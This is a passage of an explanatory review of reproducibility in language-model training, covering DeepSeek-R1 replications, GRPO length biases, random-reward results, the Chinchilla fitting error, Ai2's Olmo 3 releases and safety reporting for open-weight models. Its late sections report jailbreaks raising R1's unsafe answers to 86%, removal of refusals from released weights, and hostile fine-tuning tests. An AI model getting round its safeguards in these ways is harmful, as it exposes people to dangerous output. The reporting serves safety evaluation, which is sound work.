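| Raise the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 | Answers to the same question became nearly identical | 38% |
| Penalise answers gradually as they near the length limit | Answers ran too long | 41% |
| Give every token the same weight | Tokens in long answers counted for too little | 42% |
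| Replace questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | Such questions teach the model nothing | 50% |

The last change appears to matter most, but each change's effect may depend on the ones before it, so the individual gains are only a rough guide. The researchers also dropped the penalty for drifting from the reference copy. They released their code and a set of 17,000 mathematics questions, which makes their work far easier to repeat than DeepSeek's.

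The clipping limit shows how missing details can hinder replication. At the usual setting of 0.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 only to 0.012 before clipping stops the increase, so unusual lines of reasoning stay unusual. The ByteDance team found that 0.28 worked better. The longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the value for the first round of R1's training as 10, which allows a probability to rise elevenfold, and warns that a low value can hurt performance. The best setting may well differ between models, but if the January paper had included DeepSeek's value, other groups would have known to try a higher limit.

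Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They trained with PPO, dropped the drift penalty, and rewarded only correct answers. Their version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, 1.1 points above DeepSeek's version. AIME has 30 questions, so that lead is about a third of a question, which is effectively a tie. The two versions were also within a point of each other on MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). These results are enough to show that the method doesn't depend on GRPO. DeepSeek later reported similar findings from its own comparison, in which PPO did much worse than GRPO at the default value of one setting but nearly as well at the value Hu and colleagues had chosen.

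Hu and colleagues also report that they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps. This is misleading, because each of their steps used 8,192 answers, while each of DeepSeek's used 512. Their 1,200 steps used about 9.8 million answers in total, nearly twice the roughly 5.1 million in DeepSeek's 10,000 or so steps. Hu and colleagues could hardly have noticed this, since DeepSeek had not yet published its batch size. The ByteDance team's claim to have needed half the steps is fairer, since the team also used 512 answers per update, though it generated others that it threw away.

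Of the strong results, the one that used the least compute came from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already trained heavily on mathematics and that could score 16.7% on AIME 2024 without reinforcement learning. They trained it for 27 hours on eight A100 chips (216 GPU-hours) with Dr. GRPO, their corrected form of GRPO, and it then scored 43.3%.

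| Model | Base model | Algorithm | Reported training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base (671B) | GRPO | 10,400 steps of 512 answers | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek's 32B run | Qwen2.5-32B | GRPO | Over 10,000 steps of 512 answers | 47.0% |
| ByteDance and Tsinghua's model | Qwen2.5-32B | GRPO with changes | About half as many steps of 512 answers | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | PPO | 1,200 steps of 8,192 answers | 48.1% |
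| Oat-Zero-7B (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Dr. GRPO | 216 A100-hours | 43.3% |

Independent groups followed the same basic procedure and got comparable scores, so their results are reproductions in the ordinary scientific sense. But the comparison is loose, because DeepSeek trained its 32B model on mathematics, code and science, while the ByteDance team trained only on mathematics, which probably helped on a mathematics test. All three outside models in the table also started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, so they provide less evidence about whether the method works on other base models. *Ring-Zero* (2026) later extended R1-Zero-style training to a model with a trillion parameters, more than V3-Base has, but it tested the method on a different model and did not repeat DeepSeek's run.

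### Longer answers and the "aha moment"

DeepSeek treated the growing length of R1-Zero's answers as evidence that the model was learning, without being told, to put more computation into hard problems. Liu and colleagues found a bias in the training algorithm, GRPO, that may explain part of the growth. In its original form, GRPO divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length, so long wrong answers get a smaller penalty per token than short ones. For example, a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 gets a penalty of about 0.0012 per token if it has 500 tokens, but only about 0.00012 if it has 5,000. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

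They found a second bias in the division by the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to each question. If half are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, but if only one is correct, it is 0.24. Dividing by the smaller number roughly doubles the harder question's relative weight. Very easy questions get the same boost. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, argues that this weighting is backwards, because a model has most to learn from questions it gets right about half the time.

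Dr. GRPO leaves out both divisions. When Liu and colleagues compared it with plain GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, answers grew longer under both algorithms while rewards were rising. Once rewards levelled off, answers kept growing under plain GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers became much shorter with the correction, and accuracy held up. So some of the lengthening seems to come with better performance, and some is caused by the formula. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports the same length bias from separate experiments. Liu and colleagues also found it in all five open-source PPO programs they checked, including the one behind Open-Reasoner-Zero, so it may explain some of the longer answers in that project too.

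It is less clear whether the bias affected R1-Zero. The formula in the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO includes the division by length, but the one in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't. DeepSeek may have changed the algorithm or only simplified the formula in the report. Outsiders could tell which if they had the training code.

The "aha moment" also looks less remarkable after tests by Liu and colleagues. They gave V3-Base 500 mathematics questions and found that it already produced phrases such as "Aha!" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero produced them more often, but answers that contained them weren't reliably more accurate. DeepSeek itself found that such words became five to seven times as frequent during training. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened a pattern that the model had learned from its pretraining text. Liu and colleagues could discover this only because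 DeepSeek had released the weights of V3-Base, since the January paper gave readers no way to check the base model's behavior.

Liu and colleagues also showed that the choice of prompt can make the benefits of training look larger than they are. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five mathematics tests when it received only the question, but 7.9% when the question came wrapped in R1's instructions about tags. Reinforcement learning brought it to roughly 40% either way. A researcher who started with R1's instructions would report a gain of about 32 points, but about 25 of those points would only recover what the model could already do without the instructions. Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model that was weak at mathematics, gained very little from the same training until Liu and colleagues first trained it on more mathematical text.

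### Gains from random rewards

A few months after R1, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Rewarding wrong answers also helped. Llama and OLMo models mostly did not improve with random or wrong-answer rewards.

Training on random rewards can change a model's behavior, even though the effects should cancel out over many updates because a coin toss gives every answer the same chance of a positive advantage. Researchers have proposed two main explanations for this.

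One explanation is that Qwen2.5 had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that such contamination makes results from these models unreliable, because almost any further training may help them recall memorised answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which can't have been in the training data, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this view by tracing the change to particular layers of Qwen2.5 that, on its account, switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of what it is trying to show, because a model could start getting a question right for other reasons.

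*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers the other explanation, arguing that clipped updates under random rewards mainly make a model's answers less varied. If the model's most common answer is usually the right one, giving it more often would raise the score even though the model has learned nothing new. The paper also argues that contamination isn't responsible, because its training questions don't appear among the sources that Alibaba lists for Qwen2.5-Math. That is reasonable, but the list may be incomplete, and outsiders can't search the data. Both explanations may be partly right, since a model that has memorised an answer will also tend to give it often.

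A higher score for a Qwen2.5 model on a well-known mathematics test is weak evidence that rewarding correct answers taught it to reason. This weakens the reproductions, which relied on that kind of evidence, but doesn't make them worthless. The ByteDance team raised its score from 30% to 50% with the same base model by changing the algorithm and the handling of rewards, and memorised answers wouldn't obviously explain that difference. Researchers who test a new training method on Qwen2.5 should at least compare it with a run that uses random rewards, and try another family of models.

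The doubt applies less to R1 itself. DeepSeek tested it on AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release, and it scored 75%, slightly below its 79.8% on AIME 2024. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B fell further, from 48.1% to 36.0%. Harder questions may explain part of that drop, but the score would also fall if the Qwen base model had already seen some of the 2024 questions.

The follow-up work suggests that training drew out reasoning abilities R1's base model largely had already, rather than R1 discovering them through trial and error. DeepSeek's longer paper takes a fairly similar view, concluding that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable grader and enough computing power can unlock it.

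### What peer review added

*Nature* published the revised paper on 17 September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the referees, DeepSeek toned down descriptions that made the model sound human, though the paper still presents the "aha moment" as a demonstration of the "power and beauty" of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety. It now explains, for example, that R1 reasons in a friendly first person because DeepSeek had people and models rewrite its early training examples in that style.

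The revised paper lists about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 coding questions, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic questions for reinforcement learning, and describes how DeepSeek produced the fine-tuning examples. This would help someone assemble a similar set, but the question counts don't match the reported amount of training. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions, or about 333,000 questions in total. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a set of about 208,000 questions, but the four categories total only 80,000. Perhaps R1-Zero had a larger set than the one listed. DeepSeek gave the data to the referees as an attachment. In the preprint, it also promises to release the data to the public, but gives the address as "xxx".

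DeepSeek also reports that, to keep test questions out of the training data, it removed any text that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question or its solution. This eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. DeepSeek acknowledges that the filter can't catch paraphrased questions, so tests from before 2024 may still be contaminated. The AIME 2025 result is therefore more reliable than the better-known one from 2024.

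The referees also asked about distillation, because reports in January had suggested that DeepSeek trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told them that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It said that the web pages in V3-Base's training data included many answers written by OpenAI models, but that it had not added these on purpose. As further evidence, it applied its method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The result scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. This suggests the method can work without a reasoning model to copy from, though the score was well below R1's.

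Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's examples, but that other labs' replications suggested it hadn't needed to. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told the magazine that DeepSeek's rebuttal was as convincing as one could expect from any publication. Tunstall's argument is reasonable, but replications can only show that copying was unnecessary. To find out whether it happened, someone would have to inspect the training data and DeepSeek's records.

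The revised paper includes a long safety report, whose results are worse than its summary implies. DeepSeek rates R1's built-in safety as moderate and comparable to that of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. That is about right for direct questions from DeepSeek's own test, where R1 gave unsafe answers 25% of the time and GPT-4o 22%. When the testers added jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, R1 gave unsafe answers 86% of the time and GPT-4o 30%. DeepSeek's filters reduced R1's figure to 4%, but they are part of its hosted service and don't come with the weights.

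The cost figure attracted the most attention. DeepSeek puts the training of R1 at $294,000, based on 147,000 H800 GPU-hours at $2 an hour, the same rate it assumed for V3. R1-Zero took 101,000 of these hours, R1 took 41,000, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000. The total is about 5% of the hours that DeepSeek reported for V3. It excludes V3-Base, the model R1 was built on, which cost roughly $6 million. DeepSeek also lists no hours for its trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model, two abandoned approaches, or the six distilled models, and the figure leaves out salaries and the work of human annotators. Outsiders can download V3-Base for free, however, so the $294,000 is still relevant to what repeating the work would cost them. The real cost would depend mostly on how many attempts it took to get the missing details right.

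The referees valued the openness but did not accept all of DeepSeek's conclusions. Tunstall called the review "a very welcome precedent" and said that without such sharing it is very hard to judge whether these systems pose risks. Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, said in the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", which allows others to verify and improve the work. But he doubts that R1's written reasoning reveals how it reaches its answers. The training rewards every token of a correct answer, including detours and dead ends, so it doesn't specifically favor writing only the steps that matter. He also thinks that fixed tests can't distinguish reasoning from memory, and the experiments with random rewards support this concern.

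*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* introduces a published commentary that goes further, faulting the *Nature* paper for opaque training data, poor reproducibility and limited safety evaluation. The complaint about data is hard to dispute. The complaint about reproducibility is fair for R1 itself but less fair for the method, which others had repeated six months before the paper appeared. DeepSeek ran a large number of safety tests, but it designed many of them itself and used an OpenAI model to judge the answers, so independent testing would still be worthwhile.

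## What do released data, code and checkpoints add to a report?

With a lab's data, code and checkpoints, outsiders can redo its analysis and find out which part of the training caused a behaviour. They can seldom do either with only a report and the final weights. Sometimes a very small release would be enough. DeepMind researchers made a fitting error in an influential 2022 paper, and outsiders took two years to establish it. A three-column table would have made the error much easier to find.

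### The Chinchilla error

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) studied how a lab with a fixed amount of computing power should divide it between a larger model and more training text. After training over 400 models, they concluded that a lab that doubles a model's parameters should also double its training tokens. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb for other labs.

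They estimated the best division in three ways, one of which was to fit a formula to the results of their training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third from limited data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

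Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so with a fixed budget, a larger model (higher N) must be trained on less text (lower D). The loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. At that point, making the model 1% larger would reduce the loss as much as adding 1% more text.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to repeat this fit at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They had no table of the runs, so they took the data from a chart in the original paper. They converted the paper to a file format that stores the position and colour of every point, then read each model's size and compute from its position and its loss from its colour. The colour scale had only 256 shades, which limited the precision of the loss to about 0.01. They recovered 245 points and set aside five outliers.

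The published formula fitted the recovered points poorly, and a new fit gave quite different values:

| | E | A | α | B | β | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | About 70 |
| Epoch AI's fit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | About 20 |

The exact ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the compute budget. For the compute DeepMind spent on Chinchilla, the original values give an optimal model of about 41 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, or 59 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's values give 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, which is close to the model DeepMind built.

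Hoffmann and colleagues also gave an implausibly narrow range of uncertainty. In the formula, the best model size grows as compute raised to the power β/(α+β), and they put this exponent between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found a range about 50 times as wide, and calculated that an estimate as precise as the original would take about 600,000 training runs.

Rounding explained most of the poor fit. The paper printed β as 0.28, but the authors had left the more precise value, 0.2849, in a comment in the source file. With 100 billion tokens, using the rounded value makes the data term 13% too large.

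The other cause was a mistake in the fitting procedure. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the paper's lead authors, explained that the team had averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them. This changed the scale of the numbers, so the fitting program stopped before it reached the best values. The team estimated its uncertainty by refitting the formula to resampled data, and the program stopped early in those refits too. The values therefore hardly moved from their starting points, which made them look very precise.

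The 20-to-1 rule still held, because DeepMind's two other methods supported it. But other researchers had already used the faulty formula for different questions, such as how long to train a small model that will serve many users. Besiroglu and colleagues list several papers that did this, including some of Epoch AI's own, and say that many of the results may need revision.

The model sizes in DeepMind's paper are also uncertain. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) calculated the sizes of 50 models from the layer dimensions DeepMind reported. Every result differed from the reported size, by as much as 15.2%. They could match 44 of the 50 by changing a 4 to a 5 in the standard formula, but they could only guess why. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter held with both the reported and the recalculated sizes.

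Researchers were still using Epoch AI's recovered points in October 2026. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the usual fitting method to four sets of training runs, two of which came from published charts. They then looked for other parameter values that matched the measured losses at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The compute that a given loss would require differed between curves by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this difference came from imperfect fitting, and some from real ambiguity in the data. Readers who have the data can work out the range even when a lab prints a single curve that hides the ambiguity.

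### What Ai2 releases with Olmo 3

A list of losses lets readers check a fit, but they need much more to study how a model came to behave as it does. Ai2 releases material from every stage of Olmo 3's training:

| Stage | Purpose | Released text |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General language and knowledge | 5.9 trillion tokens, from a pool of 9 trillion |
| Midtraining | Stronger mathematics, code and question answering | 100 billion tokens, from a pool of 2 trillion |
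| Long-context extension | Use of long documents | 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, from a pool of 640 billion |
| Post-training | Reasoning, chat and use of tools | Example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and questions for reinforcement learning |

The release also includes the checkpoints, the training logs, and the code for training, testing, removing duplicates from the data and finding test questions in it. All this takes a lot of space. According to Ai2's newsletter for August 2026, Hugging Face roughly tripled Ai2's storage there to nearly two petabytes, about 30,000 times the size of Olmo 3 32B's final weights in 16-bit form.

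The pools are useful because they include text Ai2 decided not to use. Someone who thinks Ai2 filtered badly can select different text and train on it. Ettinger and colleagues also provide samples of 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for midtraining, for researchers with little computing power.

Ai2 has since added to the series without replacing its largest model. It released Olmo 3.1 in December 2025 and Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, in March 2026. Its news page lists new code for training large mixture-of-experts models in October 2026, but no new flagship by November. GeekWire reported that chief executive Ali Farhadi was stepping down, and Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training, announced in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that he was leaving too. Ai2 says it will continue to build fully open models, but much of the research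 below depends on the few organisations that build them.

### Tracing an answer to training text

Ai2 also runs OlmoTrace, which finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. It uses infini-gram, a search engine for very large collections of text. Infini-gram keeps a list of every position in the collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find a phrase, it repeatedly halves the part of the list left to search, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. With six trillion positions, this takes about 43 steps.

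OlmoTrace looks for the longest stretches of the answer that occur in the data. It favours stretches of rare words, because common phrases match millions of documents and are uninformative. It then retrieves some of the documents that contain each stretch and puts the most relevant first.

A match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that the model learned the phrase from that document. The same fact may appear in hundreds of other documents, or the model may have composed the phrase itself. The tool also misses paraphrases. It is most useful for simple questions, such as whether a surprising claim has any source, or whether a test problem the model solved was in its training data.

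Paraphrases matter especially for tests, because filters like DeepSeek's miss reworded questions. Ai2 says Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to study this problem. They found that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate apparent progress. If they'd had only the final weights, they couldn't have searched the training text for paraphrases that might explain a high score.

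Access to the data would also help settle whether Qwen2.5 gained from random rewards because it had memorised test questions. Ettinger and colleagues built a version of Olmo 3 called RL-Zero for such experiments. They compared its reinforcement-learning questions with the pretraining and midtraining text and removed the overlap. If random rewards still raised this model's score, leaked questions would be an unlikely explanation.

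### Restarting training to test one change

Tracing shows what text a model saw, but researchers need an experiment to learn how that text affected it. They can load a checkpoint and continue training from it twice, once with the original text and once with a single change. Because both runs start from the same weights, a later difference between them probably comes from the change, if it is larger than the usual variation between runs.

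This is far cheaper than training two models from scratch. At the speeds Ettinger and colleagues report, training the 32-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens would take about 14,000 GPU-hours, or $28,000 at $2 an hour. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on the 10-billion-token sample would take about 360 GPU-hours, or roughly $720. Many university groups could afford to run each version several times.

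Chang and colleagues (2024) used this method in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed training from early, middle and late checkpoints of the first OLMo and added passages about invented facts, which the model couldn't have learned earlier, to the original training text. Each time the model trained on a passage, it got better at predicting the facts, but it lost some of this improvement as training on other text continued. The improvement faded faster when the passages were exact copies than when they were paraphrases, and more slowly when each update used a larger batch. Later checkpoints were not clearly better at learning new facts than earlier ones. The results suggest why models do poorly on questions about rare subjects, since what a model learns from one mention of a fact may fade before the next mention.

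Researchers can also use checkpoints to study memorisation without any further training. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman and colleagues (2023) studied Pythia, a series of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. They wanted to know whether a lab could use a small or partly trained model to predict which passages a large model would memorise, such as those containing personal details. Small models and early checkpoints were unreliable predictors, missing many of the passages that the largest finished model could reproduce. A lab that finds no leaked personal data in a small trial model therefore can't assume that the full-sized one won't leak any.

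An outside team could not have done this with only a model's weights. It could have prompted the model and noticed some text reproduced verbatim, but without the training data it would not have known how many other passages to test or when they appeared in training. Other safety researchers have gone further and filtered dangerous subjects out of the training text to see what the model then fails to learn.

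Researchers can also use a fully open model as the baseline for a new design. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares Olmo 3 7B with a model in which a different mechanism replaces three-quarters of the attention layers. Attention lets a model look back at every earlier token, while the replacement keeps a running summary, which takes less computing on long texts. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens, and its prediction error on a sample of web text with 35% fewer.

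This is better evidence than most labs offer for new components, but the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Ai2 trained the hybrid on an "improved data mix" from the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, so part of the gain over the 7-billion-parameter model may come from the data. Ai2 also fitted scaling curves and predicts that the token savings will grow from about 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion. It acknowledges that the differences between the fitted values are not statistically conclusive, and the ambiguity that Mlodozeniec and Frei found is another reason to treat the forecast with caution. Still, anyone who doubts the comparison can check it by training just one more model, on the older data, because Ai2 has already trained the baseline.

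### Between open weights and full openness

In Islam and Zaman's audit, the fully open releases disclosed far more than the open-weight ones. Many projects fall between the two groups, and some are more open than Ai2 in one respect.

Researchers at Marin, a project led from Stanford, also describe planned experiments on a public page, attach the code, and let anyone watch the logs as the experiments run. Failed experiments stay public. This helps because labs usually report the ideas that worked and leave out the ones that didn't, a problem that releasing data and weights can't solve.

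Marin's Delphi suite shows what the Chinchilla data might have looked like if it had been released. Mlodozeniec and Frei describe 88 training runs, of which 81 are small and spread over seven compute budgets. The other seven are larger, and the largest used about 300 times the compute of the biggest small run. Researchers can fit a curve to the small runs and test its predictions on the large ones.

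Apertus is a model from Swiss universities, with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Its developers released the checkpoints, the training code and the scripts for preparing the data. They left out text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even text collected before the opt-out. They also trained the model to predict only some of the tokens in each passage, to make it less able to recite the whole passage. Outsiders can test whether this worked because they can find out which passages the model saw. If only a model's weights are released and it fails to recite a passage, the training may have prevented it, or the passage may never have been in the data.

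NVIDIA withholds the part of Nemotron's training data that it has no right to redistribute. The published part is enough for many developers. Marin, for example, used NVIDIA's web collection, Nemotron-CC, in the Delphi runs. Partial data is less useful for an audit. A search can show that a test question was in the published part, but if it finds nothing, the question could still be in the rest.

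Reflection AI, an American start-up, released the weights of Beam in October 2026. The model has about 500 billion parameters, far more than any fully open model mentioned here. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) lists code templates for fine-tuning the model and tools for measuring how customisation affects its abilities and safeguards, but doesn't mention any pretraining data. The tools should help a company check whether its own fine-tuning has weakened Beam's refusals, but they can't show where Beam learned something dangerous. The word "recipes" can mislead, because a template for changing a model isn't a record of how the lab trained it.

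Even a project that publishes all its own work can leave gaps if it builds on a model that isn't fully open. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on open search agents, doesn't count the research agent DR Tulu as fully open. DR Tulu's developers published their training pipeline, but they started from an open-weight model whose pretraining data isn't fully available.

### Do findings on smaller open models transfer?

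The main objection to this research is that fully open models are weaker than the best open-weight ones, so what researchers learn from them may not apply to the models that people actually use or worry about. Ettinger and colleagues give scores that allow a comparison among models of 32 to 70 billion parameters:

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (fully open) | K2-V2 70B (fully open) | Apertus 70B (fully open) | Qwen 3 32B (open weights) | Qwen 3 VL 32B (open weights) |
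|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.3 | 0.1 | 70.9 | 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 83.3 | 78.4 | 9.7 | 90.2 | 84.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 57.5 | 64.0 | 27.9 | 67.3 | 67.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 68.1 | 57.7 | 26.0 | 37.3 | 55.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.4 | 70.2 | 88.8 | 90.1 |

Olmo matches or beats these rivals in mathematics and instruction following but is about ten points behind in science. Apertus does very badly on some tests, partly because this version is a chat model that doesn't write out long reasoning before answering. Marin 32B appears only in the comparison of pretrained models. It scores 49.3 in mathematics and 30.8 in coding, compared with 61.9 and 39.7 for Olmo 3 and 64.7 and 48.3 for Qwen 2.5. Ai2 ran this comparison to present its own model, though it has published the test code.

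So at this size the gap had become fairly small by the end of 2025. The bigger problem is that the strongest open-weight models are much larger. By the usual rule, pretraining Olmo 3 32B took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, and pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about nine times as many. DeepSeek released V4 after Olmo 3, and Ai2 has not released a larger model since, so the gap to those models has probably grown.

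A study of how training works, such as the one on learning and forgetting facts, has a reasonable chance of carrying over to larger models, because they use much the same training procedure. Exact quantities, such as how many copies of a passage a model needs before it memorises it, are less likely to transfer. If a behaviour requires an ability that Olmo lacks, such as carrying out a long plan without help, researchers can't study that behaviour in Olmo, however much training data they have.

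The work on Pythia gives the objection some support, since researchers could not use the small models to predict which passages the largest would memorise. But they discovered this because they had a series of open models of different sizes. With such a series, researchers can measure whether an effect grows, shrinks or disappears with scale instead of assuming that it transfers.

Differences between model families can matter as much as size, as Qwen2.5's unusual response to random rewards showed, so a study that uses only popular open-weight models can also mislead. A sensible approach is to find a cause in a fully open model, whose training researchers can change, and then check for its expected effects in stronger models. For example, if training on paraphrased test questions raises Olmo's score, researchers can write new questions of equal difficulty and see whether larger models score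 lower on them than on the original test.

### Has anyone repeated a full run?

No outside group appears to have repeated the full pretraining of a large open model with the same data, code and settings. The nearest case is Instella, a 3-billion-parameter model from the chip company AMD. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025, *Instella*) trained it from scratch on 4.07 trillion tokens that Ai2 had released for an earlier model, OLMoE, using an adapted version of Ai2's code and 128 AMD chips. They then continued training three times, each on about 58 billion further tokens with a different random seed, and merged the resulting weights. Instella outperformed earlier fully open models of its size.

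AMD's model shows that an outside team can build a good model from Ai2's materials. It doesn't confirm any of Ai2's results, because AMD used a different architecture and different hardware. AMD also added other data, including 28.5 million tokens of mathematics problems generated with help from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, whose training data is undisclosed.

Repeating the main pretraining run of Olmo 3 32B would take about 977,000 GPU-hours if it went as it did for Ai2. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost nearly $2 million, and the later stages would bring the total close to the $2.75 million that Ai2's timetable implies. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter version would take at least 214,000 GPU-hours, or about $430,000. *Project Greenhouse* describes reproducing the larger OLMo models as beyond the resources of most individual research groups. A group that did have $2 million would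 probably rather build something new, as AMD did.

Checking part of the run would cost much less. A researcher could load one checkpoint, train on the same text for 1,000 steps, and compare the result with the checkpoint Ai2 saved at that point. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this would take about 1,100 GPU-hours, or $2,300. The researcher would also need the optimiser's internal state from the first checkpoint, and the weights would still differ slightly because of rounding. But a loss that closely followed the published log at several randomly chosen points would be good evidence that the released data and code produced the model.

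## Can outsiders test a model's safety when its report says little about it?

Outsiders can test much of a model's safety without help from its report if they can run the model. In 2026, government testers measured the hacking ability of several Chinese models, including one whose developer had published no results on hacking or refusals. With the weights, they could test a model without its developer's permission or filters. But testers who don't know how the developer meant the model to run may score its dangerous abilities too low and think it safer than it is.

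### What developers report about safety

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, examined the documents for ten widely downloaded language models of 2025, each from a different organisation. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals and switch off its filters, so they looked only for safeguards with some chance of surviving release:

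| Safeguard | Models whose documents mention it (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Testing what the model can do after hostile modification | 1 |
| Training the model to resist such modification | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Tracing copies and modified versions after release | 0 |

Of the six accounts of training data, only IBM's, in its report on Granite 3.3, takes up a full section. OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft each wrote roughly one paragraph, and Alibaba and Google wrote one to three sentences for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, came with no information on any of the five safeguards.

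The table doesn't count ordinary tests of refusals and jailbreaks, so DeepSeek-R1 gets no credit for the safety report that DeepSeek added to the R1 paper. Casper and colleagues also stress that developers may have used safeguards they didn't mention. Staged release is a likely example, since a lab that offers a model through its own service before publishing the weights has released it in stages, whatever its reasons. But developers may have had little worth reporting about resistance to modification, because outside testers have repeatedly defeated the known methods for achieving it.

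The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies more broadly on their safety practices. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. Three companies failed: xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe. xAI scored 0.65, just short of the 0.7 needed for a D−.

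One of the six areas, risk assessment, covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside testing before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ in it and Meta got a D+, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai all failed. The last four are known largely for models with downloadable weights, which a developer can't withdraw if a later test finds a problem.

The grades partly measure how willing a company is to engage with the institute and its causes. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey, which five of the nine did, and for endorsing a public statement on superintelligence. The grades also depend on whether a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning, which no developer can reliably do after publishing the weights. And they measure little of how a particular model behaves. Z.ai failed on risk assessment, but its next model did quite well on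 one of the security tests described below.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Of the models in the table, only gpt-oss has a test of hostile modification. Before OpenAI released it in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could retrain an existing model but not build a similar one from scratch.

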